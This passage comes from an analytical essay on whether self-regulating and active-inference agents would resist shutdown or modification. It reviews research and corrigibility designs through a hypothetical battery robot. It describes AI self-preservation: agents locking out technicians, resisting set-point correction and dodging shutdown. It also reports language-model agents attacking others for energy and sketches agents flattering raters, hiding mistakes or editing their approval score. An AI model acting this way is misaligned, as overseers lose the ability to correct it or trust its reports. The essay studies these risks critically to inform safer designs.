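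The blogger leventov, who writes about active inference, is more pessimistic and finds it "far from obvious" that active inference agents could accept correction even in principle. The worry is again that an agent might put its belief that it minimises free energy ahead of whatever people try to impose. But a robot that aims for 70 minimises free energy just as much as one that aims for 50, so the objection would apply better to replacing the whole design.

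### A cost on changing oneself

Buteau (2026), in *The Explosion Afraid of Itself*, goes further and argues that an active inference agent has a built-in reason to avoid large changes to any part of its model. He is mainly concerned with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly uses its new capabilities to improve itself further. He thinks avoiding such changes would slow the process down.

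The agent's model has four parts: how states of the world produce readings (perception), how states follow one another (dynamics), which readings the agent prefers, and what it initially believes about the state of the world. Buteau treats the settings of the model as part of the world that the model describes. The agent therefore scores a change to them by expected free energy, as it does any other action. It has no built-in preference for staying as it is, so a change can score poorly only because of its consequences.

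Buteau finds two such drawbacks. The first is the agent's uncertainty about what a changed version of itself would observe. To know this exactly, the agent would have to run that version in full, which takes too much computation. It therefore makes an estimate, and stops refining it when further effort would be a greater burden than the remaining uncertainty. Buteau argues that this uncertainty grows at least as fast as the square of the size of the change.

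He measures the size of a change by a distance between probability distributions. For two distributions p and q over the same readings, it is

d = 2 arccos( Σ √(p × q) )

Suppose a gauge has two readings and is right 90 per cent of the time. Replacing it with one that is right 80 per cent of the time is a change of 0.28, and replacing it with one that is right 70 per cent of the time is a change of 0.52. If the penalty is proportional to the square of the change, it is about 3.3 times as large for the second replacement as for the first.

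The other penalty is risk, and it applies to all four parts of the model. Buteau's agent predicts where its changed behaviour would lead and compares the result with its present preferences, which makes it "realistic" in the terms of Everitt and colleagues. If the agent is already close to what it prefers, it expects almost any large change to move it away, and Buteau argues that this penalty also grows at least with the square of the change. In the battery example, likewise, moving a set-point by d raises the risk by d²/(2v).

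If the agent plans a whole series of changes in advance, it judges every later version against its original self, so the penalty grows with each step. Ten equal steps in the same direction incur penalties proportional to 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100. If the agent instead decides on one small step at a time, each new version judges the next step against itself, and the penalties stay small. The technician who visits ten times takes advantage of this by making one small change per visit.

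Buteau relies on four assumptions:

- The agent scores changes to itself by expected free energy, just as it scores everything else.
- It can't afford to predict exactly what a changed version of itself would do.
- Different models lead to different behaviour, by at least some fixed proportion of the distance between them. Only the argument about risk needs this.
- Changes to the model make a difference to what the agent observes, in situations that it actually encounters.

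The assumption about prediction seems the most doubtful. It is plausible for a large, complex model, but some large changes are easy to predict. If the technician adds 20 units to every reading of the gauge, the robot knows exactly what it will see. Buteau also argues that more capable agents have a stronger reason to avoid modification because they understand themselves better. But better self-understanding should also help an agent predict its successor, which would reduce the uncertainty behind that reason.

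The penalty for a change can also be smaller than the benefit. Replacing the gauge that is right 90 per cent of the time with one that is right 99 per cent of the time is a change of 0.44. If the penalty is half the square of this, it is about 0.10 nats. The better gauge reduces ambiguity by 0.27 nats, so the agent should prefer it. Buteau allows for such exceptions.

### Tests on toy models

Buteau tested the argument on randomly generated models with 3 to 12 hidden states and 28 to 1,738 parameters. He changed their perception along four kinds of path, from straight lines to random walks, and measured how much the old and new models' predictions differed. The difference grew roughly with the square of the distance moved on every kind of path, with exponents between 2.01 and 2.08.

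This agrees with his formula, as expected, because for small changes the measure he used is always about half the square of the distance, for any pair of distributions. The test shows how wrong an agent would be if it assumed that its perception hadn't changed, but not that it would be this uncertain after trying to predict the change.

A more direct measure of uncertainty grew much faster, with roughly the 4.5th power of the distance. Buteau takes this to mean that the real cost is higher than his minimum. But if the pattern continued for smaller changes, the measure would eventually fall below any minimum based on the square of the distance, so the result is hard to reconcile with his theorem for small changes.

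He compared how changes to each of the four parts of the model affected predicted risk. In models that were close to their preferences, large changes to those preferences raised predicted risk by about 0.007 nats on average. This was at least eight times the average increase for any other single part, and the only increase clearly above the noise. It grew roughly in proportion to the size of the change, rather than to its square.

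A penalty of 0.007 nats would rarely change which plan an agent chooses. Buteau's agents multiply differences in expected free energy by 16 when choosing a plan, but even then a plan without the change would be only about 11 per cent more probable than an otherwise equal plan with it. The 0.007 figure depends on how he generated the models, and for the battery robot with a precise set-point the penalty is 50 nats per step. An engineer can't assume that the penalty will be large without checking how precise the agent's preferences are.

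He also tried an agent that changed itself to increase its empowerment. It mostly changed its model of dynamics, so it had almost no uncertainty about perception. Its predicted risk rose slightly, from about a millionth of a nat to a ten-thousandth.

### When the agent expects to fail

The argument about risk depends on the agent doing well. Buteau calls an agent "desperate" if its own model predicts it won't get what it prefers. A large change might then improve its prospects, so the agent has less reason to avoid one.

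In his tests, he gave some models preferences that they had no good way of satisfying. For these desperate models, the best of a set of random large changes reduced predicted risk by between 0.21 and 0.38 nats, compared with between 0.002 and 0.011 nats for the models that were doing well. On average, however, large changes to preferences raised the risk of the desperate models by about 0.013 nats, more than for the others.

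Suppose the battery robot's charger is failing and can't bring its charge above 30. The robot should accept a new model of the building that helps it find another charger. It has no reason to accept a new set-point of 30, because it judges the change by its current set-point of 50, and the change wouldn't bring its charge any closer to that. Failing to reach a set-point gives a realistic agent more reason to change how it pursues that set-point, but no more reason to change the set-point itself.

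Buteau thinks the relaxation is desirable. If the agent's preferences are about what happens to people, it will be desperate when they are in trouble, which is when they would want it to take risks. The battery robot's preferences are about its own charge, so it might be desperate while everyone around it is fine. An attacker could also make the robot desperate by cutting off its power, then offer it new software.

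People may not respond to repeated failure by overhauling themselves, either. *Allostatic Self-efficacy* proposes that when the brain persistently fails to return the body to its expected state, it comes to believe it has little control. The paper also proposes that this belief underlies fatigue and can lead to depression. An artificial agent with a similar belief might stop trying to change anything.

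### What the cost leaves out

Buteau measured the downsides of changing an agent but didn't measure what agents choose, so he doesn't know whether those downsides would lead an agent to reject a large change. He proposes a test in which an agent chooses among several ready-made successors. If it picked successors very different from itself as often as similar ones, his account of what deters it would be wrong.

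He also argues that the agent would assign an unlimited penalty to a change that destroyed its perception. This can't be right for an agent with a finite set of readings. Its uncertainty about which model produced a reading can't exceed the logarithm of the number of possible readings, which is 4.6 nats for a gauge with a hundred possible readings. If the robot knows its gauge will be stuck at 50, it has no uncertainty about the reading.

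The theorems cover only changes that the agent makes to itself. If someone else tampers with its parameters or feeds it misleading data, the agent has no chance to evaluate the change first, and Buteau says that other safeguards are necessary. The case of the technician at the door falls between these two, because the robot doesn't make the change but does choose whether to lock the door. If it foresees the new set-point, it can score that choice by expected free energy, and the penalty that was supposed to stop it from corrupting itself becomes a reason to keep the technician out.

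Buteau acknowledges that the agent also resists change "toward better alignment", and that the correction of a badly designed agent has to come from outside its own objective. A robot whose designer mistakenly typed a set-point of 50 instead of 70 has as much reason to lock the door to prevent a change as one whose designer meant 50.

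## Experiments with agents that must regulate themselves

The analysis of the battery robot assumes that the robot pursues the objective its designer wrote. In practice, a designer can write "keep the charge near 50" into a prompt or reward function and get a machine that does something else. Experiments can test whether agents regulate themselves as intended, and what else they do to stay within bounds.

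### Language models that overshoot their targets

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models simple text-based regulation tasks. In the easiest, the model reads the level of one internal quantity and decides how many potatoes to eat. Each potato raises the level by one. The level also changes randomly by between −5 and +3 at every step, so without food it falls by one per step on average. The model earns one point for each potato, but if the level is more than ten units from its target, the model loses ten points for every unit of deviation. A harder version has two independent quantities, each with its own target.

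Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested two small models from 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each model did each task ten times, for 100 steps per run. Its prompt included the full history of readings, choices and scores.

Both models mostly succeeded when they had to regulate one quantity, but with two, both sometimes pushed one quantity far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini regulated both quantities well for about 40 steps. It then kept adding to the second one when it was already too high, and by step 100 that quantity was 227 units above its target of 100. In another run, the model began overshooting at step 8. From step 31, it raised the amount it added by five at almost every step, from 15 to 325, and the quantity ended 10,978 units above its target.

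The points for eating can't explain the overeating. At step 98 of the second run, the model earned 320 points for eating and lost about 107,000 for the excess. An agent that maximised its score would have stopped near the top of the permitted band. Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare the models to runaway optimisers, which fits how the models behaved better than how they scored.

They don't report how often the models failed. Some runs went well from start to finish, and in many others the models behaved sensibly for tens of steps before failing. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the same work, that a model that had begun to overshoot usually didn't recover. They prefer individual runs to averages because the failures start at different steps and affect different quantities, so an average would blur them. This is a good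 reason not to average the deviations, but they could still have counted the failed runs. Without a count, we can't tell whether the problem affects two runs in ten or nine in ten.

The printed examples of runaway eating in the two-quantity task all come from GPT-4o mini. In the much milder example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model answered only 0 or 7 for each quantity but kept both within about 15 units of their targets in the steps shown.

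Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several possible explanations. The models may copy their own recent answers instead of responding to the readings, or fall back on maximising when uncertain. Their training may have combined different goals by simple addition, which can favour pursuing one goal and neglecting the rest. Long repetitive tasks may also gradually shift a model's internal state. Copying seems plausible for the run in which the amounts went 15, 20, 25, 30, since this pattern is easy to continue. Hiding the history could test this, because the current readings are enough to choose well.

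These results show that putting a homeostatic objective in a prompt doesn't reliably produce a homeostatic agent. They are much weaker evidence about self-protection, because the simulation never ended early, however far a quantity strayed, so the models had no death to avoid and no use for reserves. Both models are also much less capable than current ones, which may well do better.

### Trained agents that fail to learn moderation

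This kind of failure might be specific to language models, which learn mostly from text. Pihlakas (2025), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, also tested agents that learned by trial and error. The agents move around a grid of 25 squares that contains food and, in some tasks, water or dangers. In the homeostatic tasks, they lose points for having too little or too much food or water in their bodies.

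Pihlakas used three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, each with three kinds of neural network. Each agent trained for about a million steps and then faced 100 test episodes of 400 steps each, with new layouts. He repeated this 100 times for each combination of algorithm and network. The table shows average scores for the best agents trained with DQN, an algorithm that learns to estimate the value of each action. It also shows scores for an agent that moves at random, an agent that follows hand-written rules, and GPT-4o mini.

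| Task | Random moves | Best DQN agent | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Eat while avoiding dangerous squares | −1.15 | 19.81 | 19.85 | 19.89 |
| Keep food within limits | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and water within limits | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

The DQN agents learned to eat without limit and to avoid danger almost perfectly, but in the homeostatic tasks they did no better than chance. The hand-written rules show that those tasks are solvable. When the test layout was the same as in training, the best score for regulating food rose only to −72.91. The total scores don't show whether the agents ate too much or too little. GPT-4o mini had only one trial per task, so its scores are less certain.

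However, reinforcement learning can produce homeostatic behaviour. Yoshida's simulated agent, for example, learned to keep its battery level near its set-point. The failures in Pihlakas's tests may come from the algorithms, the amount of training or how he set up the rewards, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these causes.

Whether an agent accepts shutdown also depends on how reliably its training works. Pihlakas mentions DQN experiments in which an agent did notably well in 95 per cent of trials and failed badly in the other 5 per cent. Suppose the battery robot's designer scores being off so that the robot should accept shutdown, and training works 95 times out of 100. Among 100 robots trained separately, there would be about five whose behaviour at shutdown nobody could predict from the objective.

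### Protective behaviour that nobody rewarded

Older experiments offer better evidence of what self-regulating agents do to protect themselves. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, rewarded agents for being in familiar states:

reward = log p(state)

Here p is a probability distribution that the agent fits to the states it has visited in the current episode. The reward is negative surprise, as in the free energy principle, but an active inference agent would get p from its designer, as a preference prior, instead of learning it.

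Berseth and colleagues chose environments that become disorderly unless the agent acts. In the game Tetris, blocks pile up at random. In scenes from the shooting game Doom, enemies throw fireballs. In a simulated "haunted house", pursuers follow the agent until it finds its way through randomly placed doors to a room they can't enter. Simulated humanoid robots have to stay upright on a moving platform, at the edge of a cliff, or while objects fly at them.

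The agents learned to clear rows of blocks, shoot enemies, escape their pursuers and keep their balance without any reward specific to these tasks. To escape the haunted house, the agent had to accept unfamiliar surroundings at first so that it could reach the quiet room later.

This is clear evidence that an agent can learn to remove or escape threats only because they disturb its surroundings. A robot trained this way might treat an operator who turns up at unpredictable times as another disturbance. But Berseth and colleagues point out that in a static environment the agent may find a trivial way to avoid surprise. Being switched off might be one such way, since a robot that is off has very stable readings.

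A small calculation shows how these effects could combine. Suppose the robot has ten possible readings while running and has recorded each one ten times. It has never been off, but its model includes "off" as an eleventh reading. It estimates probabilities from its counts, adding one to each count so that no probability is zero, and it keeps counting and scoring while off.

| Steps ahead | Total surprise if off | Total surprise if running |
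|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 23 |
| 40 | 84 | 92 |

Being off is very surprising to the robot at first but becomes less so with each step, while its readings when running stay as varied as before. The robot should therefore resist shutdown if it plans ten steps ahead and accept it if it plans 40 ahead. A longer horizon weakens the reason to resist because what counts as normal for the robot changes with its experience. With a fixed preference prior that makes "off" improbable, a longer horizon would strengthen that reason.

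Agents with explicit bodily needs have also learned behaviour that nobody rewarded directly. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* describes a "neural homeostat", a learning agent whose reward depends only on information about its own bodily state. It learned continuous motor control well enough to keep that state stable. Keramati and Gutkin's reward for reducing deviation follows the same general principle, that movement has value only if it helps the body.

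Exploration can appear in the same way. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) describes a grid with several resources, each meeting a different need. An agent that stays at a rich source of one resource leaves its other needs unmet, so it has a reason to move on. In related simulations, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* compares agents that handle each need in a separate module with agents that combine all their needs into a single measure of success. The modular agents explored without an added reward for exploring, and they coped better when the environment changed or the number of needs grew.

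Exploring is less worrying than shooting enemies for the question of shutdown, but both show that a simple internal goal can produce behaviour the designer never specified. Whether that behaviour includes protecting the power switch depends on what the agent encounters in training. An agent that has never been switched off cannot have learned that the switch matters, unless its model represents the switch.

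Of these environments, the one in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) comes closest to having an off state. Its two agents each need to maintain their energy level. An agent whose level drops below −0.7 can't move until its partner feeds it, and the episode ends if either level falls below −1. While both can move, each has a 1 in 2,000 chance per step of an accident that disables it.

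A disabled agent resembles a robot that someone has switched off and may switch on again. But the accidents that disable agents happen by chance, so an agent has no operator to obstruct. A version in which the partner could choose to disable the agent would be much more informative.

### Language models that need energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language model agents on a simulated grid of 30 by 30 squares, where an agent dies if it runs out of energy. Staying still uses one unit of energy, moving uses two, and reproducing uses 150. A food source provides 50 units. Agents can also send messages, share energy, and kill each other for energy.

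The prompt explained these rules but included no instruction to survive. It mentioned death and killing, though, which may have suggested a survival game to models trained on human stories. Masumori and Ikegami tried milder wording for the attacks in preliminary runs and saw similar behaviour.

When tested alone, the models looked for food, and GPT-4.1 reached nearly 3,000 units of energy over 200 steps, although moving at every step would have used only 400. This resembles the open-ended stockpiling that critics expect of agents concerned with survival, but extra energy did no harm in this world and the agents had no other task. In a later experiment with many agents, those running on GPT-4.1-mini mostly stayed put once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, while those running on GPT-4o kept exploring. So some models behaved as if they had enough energy, even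 though no rule defined how much was enough.

Masumori and Ikegami then placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in half. One agent announced its attack by saying, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive." The other five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83 per cent of trials.

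An attack could delay death but not prevent it. An agent with 20 units could last about 20 steps by staying still, and taking another 20 units would roughly double that. A robot that earns a point for every viable step would gain from the attack, but one scored only on its chance of never running out over a long horizon would gain nothing, because without food it would run out anyway. The models may not have had the information that no food would ever arrive, so we can't tell from their choices which of these two robots they resembled.

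Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" reduced GPT-4o's attacks from 83 to 17 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50 per cent to none. Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked half the time. Masumori and Ikegami take the drop in GPT-4o's attacks as a sign that its earlier aggression reflected a genuine survival instinct. It seems at least as likely that the models were continuing whatever kind of story the prompt suggested, since a stable drive to survive shouldn't depend so much on one sentence.

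The samples are also small. Masumori and Ikegami don't state how many trials they ran, but all the percentages and accompanying averages fit six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five in six trials to one in six. By a standard exact test, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

### A task that endangers the agent

In another experiment, Masumori and Ikegami instructed each agent to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. The path was safe in one version but led through poison in the other, where the prompt included a warning that an agent would die soon after stepping on the poison.

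| Model | Compliance, safe route | Compliance, poisoned route |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% |

Some agents gave up an assigned task when it threatened their existence, which is the most relevant result for the shutdown question. GPT-4o also hesitated much more at the edge of the poison than on the safe route, often moving sideways or turning back.

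But refusing to enter the poison doesn't show that an agent valued survival for its own sake. An agent that cared only about the treasure might also turn back if it expected to die before reaching it. Even the three models that always complied advanced only 6.7 squares north on average, compared with 13 to 14 on the safe route, presumably because the poison killed them. Such an agent might also refuse because it suspected that the person giving the instruction had overlooked the danger.

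A better test would let the agent complete the task and then die. For example, the poison could act only after the agent had handed over the treasure. An agent that valued survival only for finishing its task would then have no reason to refuse, but an agent with a viability objective would have a reason if that objective counted death as failure.

Masumori and Ikegami warn that larger models are more aggressive and that survival behaviour may therefore become a greater problem as AI improves. Their results on this are mixed. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 neither abandoned the task nor attacked, while GPT-4o did both. Differences in how companies trained the models could matter more than size. All eight models predate the current generation, so the results don't show what today's strongest models would do.

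### Shutdown tests without a need to survive

The recent tests of language models with an actual shutdown mechanism don't give the models any quantity to regulate. In the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, the only task was to solve maths problems, and some leading models often got round a shutdown.

Thorstad notes that nothing harmful was at stake in that task. He thinks most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models might count as evidence against widespread resistance. He doubts that the findings are strong evidence that models resist when both the shutdown request and the reasons for it are clear.

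The experiment provides a baseline for homeostatic agents. If an engineer told a language model to keep the battery robot's charge within limits and the model disabled the off switch, the viability objective might not be the cause, because the same model might have done this while solving maths problems. To find out, the engineer would need to run the same model in the same situation with an ordinary task and compare how often it resisted shutdown in each case.

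Other researchers have used comparisons of this kind. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, describes how Migliarini and colleagues (2026) looked for self-preservation bias by swapping the roles in decisions about replacing software. He also cites work by Potter and colleagues on models that act to preserve another model. An objective about an agent's own battery would give the agent no reason to do this.

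Davaripour asked a very small model to choose between keeping a process running and letting it stop. When the model chose to keep it running, he tried to change the answer by adjusting the model's internal activity. In 192 new scenarios, half of them about shutdown, this changed the answer in only two, and in each case only when he listed the options in one particular order. No real process was at risk, and the answers measure which option the model assigns a higher probability, so they are weak evidence of how an agent would act if it had to spend effort or charge to keep running.

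### The missing test

None of these experiments pairs a homeostatic or active inference agent with an operator who can switch it off and whom it could obstruct. Some give the agent a target to maintain, others let it die, and Schlatter and colleagues threaten it with shutdown. Buteau's toy models concern modification rather than shutdown.

Pihlakas plans related experiments. In one proposed environment, some agents can change the objectives of their subordinates, and the subordinates can obstruct the changes or bring them about. In another, an agent can create helpers that share the intended goals or helpers that are runaway optimisers, and must learn to create only the first type. The second environment would be relevant to Byrnes's worry that a restrained agent might build an unrestrained one.

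A basic off-switch test would be easy to run. On Pihlakas's 25-square grid, a robot with 101 possible charge levels and an on/off switch has 25 × 101 × 2 = 5,050 states, few enough for a computer to calculate the best policy without any training. The result would mostly confirm what the algebra already implies about how the robot scores being off.

Training the robot would make the test more informative. An engineer could train three groups of robots, scoring being off as failure for the first and as success for the second, and never turning the third off before the test. The engineer could then measure how much charge each robot gives up to keep the operator away from the switch. The engineer can't predict the third group's behavior from the objective alone, and the same is true of a robot whose designer forgot about the off switch.

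## Designs meant to make such an agent accept shutdown

A designer can write the robot's objective to account for the off switch. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, mostly for AI systems in general, so the battery robot is a useful test of whether they suit an agent that regulates itself.

### Making shutdown the goal

The simplest change is to give the agent a higher score for being off than for running, which makes it seek shutdown instead of merely accepting it. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes such an agent as fairly safe but not very useful, since it shuts itself down instead of working.

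Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. To make it useful, its designers put obstacles in the way of that goal. For example, they lock the off button in a safe and open the safe once the AI has done enough work. If the AI learns to hack, it will crack the safe and switch itself off, so the button also works as a tripwire for dangerous abilities. Once shut down, the AI can't keep checking that it succeeded, as an AI built to make paperclips might. But if its goal is only a temporary shutdown, it might first set up defences so that nobody can disable it for good while it is off.

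The scheme is a poor fit for the battery robot, because the robot could skip the work and let its battery run flat unless the designer made sure a flat battery didn't count as being off.

Even then, the robot might provoke people into switching it off. Suppose it loses 100 points for each step it runs and nothing while it is off. It loses 800 points if it earns its shutdown through eight steps of work, but only 100 if it breaks a window and someone switches it off after one step. Goldstein and Robinson suggest answering misbehaviour with a "slow shutdown", in which the AI keeps running with too little computing power to do anything. If the slow shutdown lasts for the remaining nine of the robot's ten steps, breaking the window loses it 1,000 points, so working is better. They see provocation as a sign that the designers should adjust the obstacles and try again, which is possible because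 the AI has shut down safely.

Training could also instil the wrong goal. An AI that learns to value pressing the shutdown button, rather than being off, has a reason to disconnect the button so it can keep pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson also accept that their AI may resist having its shutdown goal removed, so a robot built this way might welcome being switched off but resist being modified.

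Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, adds a secondary goal, which the AI pursues if it can't shut itself down. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, which limit what it can reach. The inner one is deliberately weak, and the off button is just outside it. Any worrying ability should be enough for the AI to get out of the inner sandbox and reach the button. For instance, a single visit to a particular website could shut the AI down, so it could stop as soon as it gained free access to the internet.

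Conitzer sketches a proof that developers using this method would never create a dangerous AI, given these assumptions:

- Every dangerous set of abilities includes a lesser set that is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI with roughly that lesser set before they build a dangerous one.
- That AI escapes and presses the button immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger AIs.

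Conitzer calls these assumptions strong. The last seems the least likely to hold, because developers who want a working product will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. People might also depend on an AI for years before it reaches the button.

Another option, which Goldstein and Robinson attribute to Nate Soares and colleagues (2015), is to weight an AI's normal goal and its shutdown goal so that it is always indifferent to whether someone presses the shutdown button. For the battery robot, a fixed score for being off would not work, because it would have to be adjusted to match every change in the score for staying on. The robot would then have no reason to provoke anyone into switching it off, but also no reason to repair a broken off switch. Goldstein and Robinson think it would be considerably harder to train an AI to have such precisely weighted goals than to train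 it to seek shutdown.

### No preference about how long it runs

Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between lives of different lengths. The agent can still prefer one ten-step life to another, but it has no preference between any ten-step life and any five-step life, however good or bad they are. Unlike indifference, this lack of preference persists when either option improves slightly.

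In practice, an agent can rarely choose how long it runs and can usually only change the odds. Thornley argues that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift the odds between outcomes if it has no preference between them. Similarly, a customer with no preference between the ice cream flavours on a prize wheel won't bribe the shop to rig it.

Suppose the battery robot earns a point for each step within its limits, and staff will send it a shutdown signal after five or ten steps. If it leaves the door open, there is a 90 per cent chance of the early signal. Locking the door cuts that chance to 10 per cent but uses so much charge that the robot spends one step outside its limits.

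| | Door open | Door locked |
|---|---|---|
| Points if the signal comes after 5 steps | 5 | 4 |
| Points if the signal comes after 10 steps | 10 | 9 |
| Expected points | 5.5 | 8.5 |

A robot that maximises expected points locks the door. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of time it could run. Locking the door is worse at both lengths, so the agent leaves it open.

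A viability objective still gives the robot a reason to recharge after this change, because Thornley measures a life by when the agent receives the shutdown signal, not by when it stops working. If the robot's battery runs out after four steps and the signal comes after ten, it has had a ten-step life with only four good steps. Its goal has changed from staying within its limits for as long as possible to staying within them until someone tells it to stop. If an empty battery counted as the end of a life, lasting longer would no longer be a reason to recharge.

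This design comes closer than the others to separating self-maintenance from resistance, but the robot may still obstruct the operator. Unplugging the charger is not a shutdown signal, so the robot still has reason to guard the plug. If the off switch is in the charger room, the robot may lock the room to protect its power supply and accidentally keep the operator from the switch. Thornley recommends several separate ways to send the signal, so that the agent is unlikely to block them all by chance.

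An agent that ignores how its actions affect the odds of shutdown can also be reckless. Suppose a robot could recharge by stealing power from other machines, but doing so would make staff likely to switch it off. The robot would not treat that risk as a reason not to steal. Thornley replies that people can at least shut such an agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing.

A subtler problem arises if the agent can make arrangements before it learns a relevant fact. Suppose there is an even chance that the robot's charger is broken. If it is, the battery lasts five steps, and staff leave the robot on for all ten. If the charger works, there is an 80 per cent chance that staff will switch the robot off after five steps. The robot could build a helper that obstructs them only if the charger works, which reduces that chance to 20 per cent. Five-step lives would still earn 5 points, but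 ten-step lives would earn 7.2 points on average instead of 5.8, because more of them would have a working charger. The robot should therefore build the helper if doing so takes away no viable steps. If it takes away one, and the two lengths have equal weight, the helper is no longer worth building. Thornley accepts that the problem is real, but expects such arrangements to have large enough drawbacks that they will rarely matter.

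Thorstad describes a test by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds. Each world had a button that extended the game. The training rewarded agents for varying the length of their games and for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time they had. The agents did nearly as well as possible on both measures.

Thorstad objects that this makes agents less useful. In one example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both of the game's coins, while the neutral agent does so only about half the time. We can make the loss as large as we like by putting more coins within reach of an agent that presses the button. The loss matters little to the owners of a robot that only has to keep its battery charged. It may matter more for a robot with a job, which wouldn't go to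 any trouble to ask for two more steps to finish a repair, even if the staff would gladly agree.

### Leaving the agent unsure of its set-points

A robot that is unsure of its set-point can treat a technician's choice as evidence about what the set-point is, and a designer can apply the same idea to shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that aims to benefit a person but doesn't know exactly what the person wants. The robot can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

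Let U be the plan's value to the person, and let being off be worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, waiting beats the robot's next best option by

the smaller of E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)

Neither the benefit the robot would lose by switching itself off nor the harm it would risk by acting at once can be negative, so the robot never has a reason to disable the switch.

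Suppose the battery robot plans to hold its charge at 70. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that the plan is worth 10 to the staff and a 30 per cent chance that it damages the battery and is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 7 − 6, or 1. Waiting for the staff to review the plan has an expected value of 7, because they will stop it if it is harmful, so waiting is better by 6.

That advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and also if people make mistakes. If the staff are wrong in a fraction e of cases, waiting is worth 7 − 13e, so the robot should wait as long as they are wrong less than 46 per cent of the time. If the robot is 99 per cent sure its plan is good, it should wait only if the staff are wrong less than about 2 per cent of the time. A robot that could learn the right set-point from a manual might therefore stop deferring to its operators once it had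 read the manual.

Sometimes people don't want a robot to let someone switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. If a robot sees shutdown as a random event, like a lightning strike, waiting for a person to decide whether to switch it off is never better than the best of its other options. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot that is very uncertain about what people want will defer to them so often that it is too inefficient to be useful.

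Private information gives the robot another reason to disable the switch. If it alone knows that a power cut is coming, it may expect the staff to see a charge of 70, assume a fault and switch it off. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI can always defer to a rational person who is fully informed, but need never defer if it is fully informed itself. Telling the person more, or the AI less, can make the AI less willing to defer.

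The bigger difficulty for a homeostatic agent is that the robot in the game wants what the person wants. A robot that wants to stay within its own limits, but is unsure what they are, might accept a technician's new set-point. It would have no such reason to let an operator switch it off to save electricity, because that decision gives it no information about its limits. For it to accept that kind of shutdown, the designer has to make serving the operators its goal and leave it unsure whether they want it running.

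*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) includes an explicit shutdown instruction in the person's message to the machine. Preferences about shutdown and preferences about anything else must not depend on each other. What the robot had learned about the best level of charge would then not affect a request to turn off.

### Regulating approval

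The designer could also make human approval one of the quantities the robot regulates. For example, staff could rate the robot from 0 to 10, with a set-point of 8. Locking the operator out would lower the rating, so the robot would have a reason not to do it. It would also have no reason to seek more approval once its rating reached 8.

Whether this is enough depends on the weights and, again, on how the off state is scored. Suppose the robot counts its charge as zero when off, which gives a penalty of 2,500 points per step, compared with 100 while running. Resisting shutdown would lower its rating from 8 to 3. If the designer multiplies the squared deviation in rating by 100, resisting adds 2,500 points per step to the 100 for running, for a total of 2,600. The robot should then accept shutdown, but only by 100 points per step.

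That calculation assumes the robot keeps its rating of 8 while off. If its software instead records a missing rating as zero, being off adds a penalty of 6,400 points per step, and the robot has more reason to resist shutdown than it had without the approval goal.

The penalty for resisting also disappears if nobody notices. If the robot can delay the operator in a way that looks like a jammed door, it gains nothing by admitting it. More generally, a regulator acts on whatever changes its variable, and here that includes people. The robot could do good work, but it could also flatter the staff, hide its mistakes, steer strict raters towards other machines, or change the number in the file. Goldstein and Robinson describe a similar result of training in a simpler setting, where an AI that was supposed to pick up a simulated ball learned to fool its human judges by hovering its hand in front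 of the ball.

A two-sided penalty would also give the robot a reason to disappoint people, because at a rating of 10 it would lose 400 points per step for being rated too highly. The designer can avoid this by penalising only ratings below 8.

Preventing the robot from managing people's opinions is harder. One approach is to score each plan by whether the staff, as they are now, would approve of it if they knew everything the robot knows. The robot would then gain nothing by changing their minds later or hiding facts from them. But nobody can measure this hypothetical approval directly, so the robot has to estimate it. This makes the design a version of the off-switch game, and the robot's willingness to defer again depends on how sure it is that it already knows what the staff would approve.

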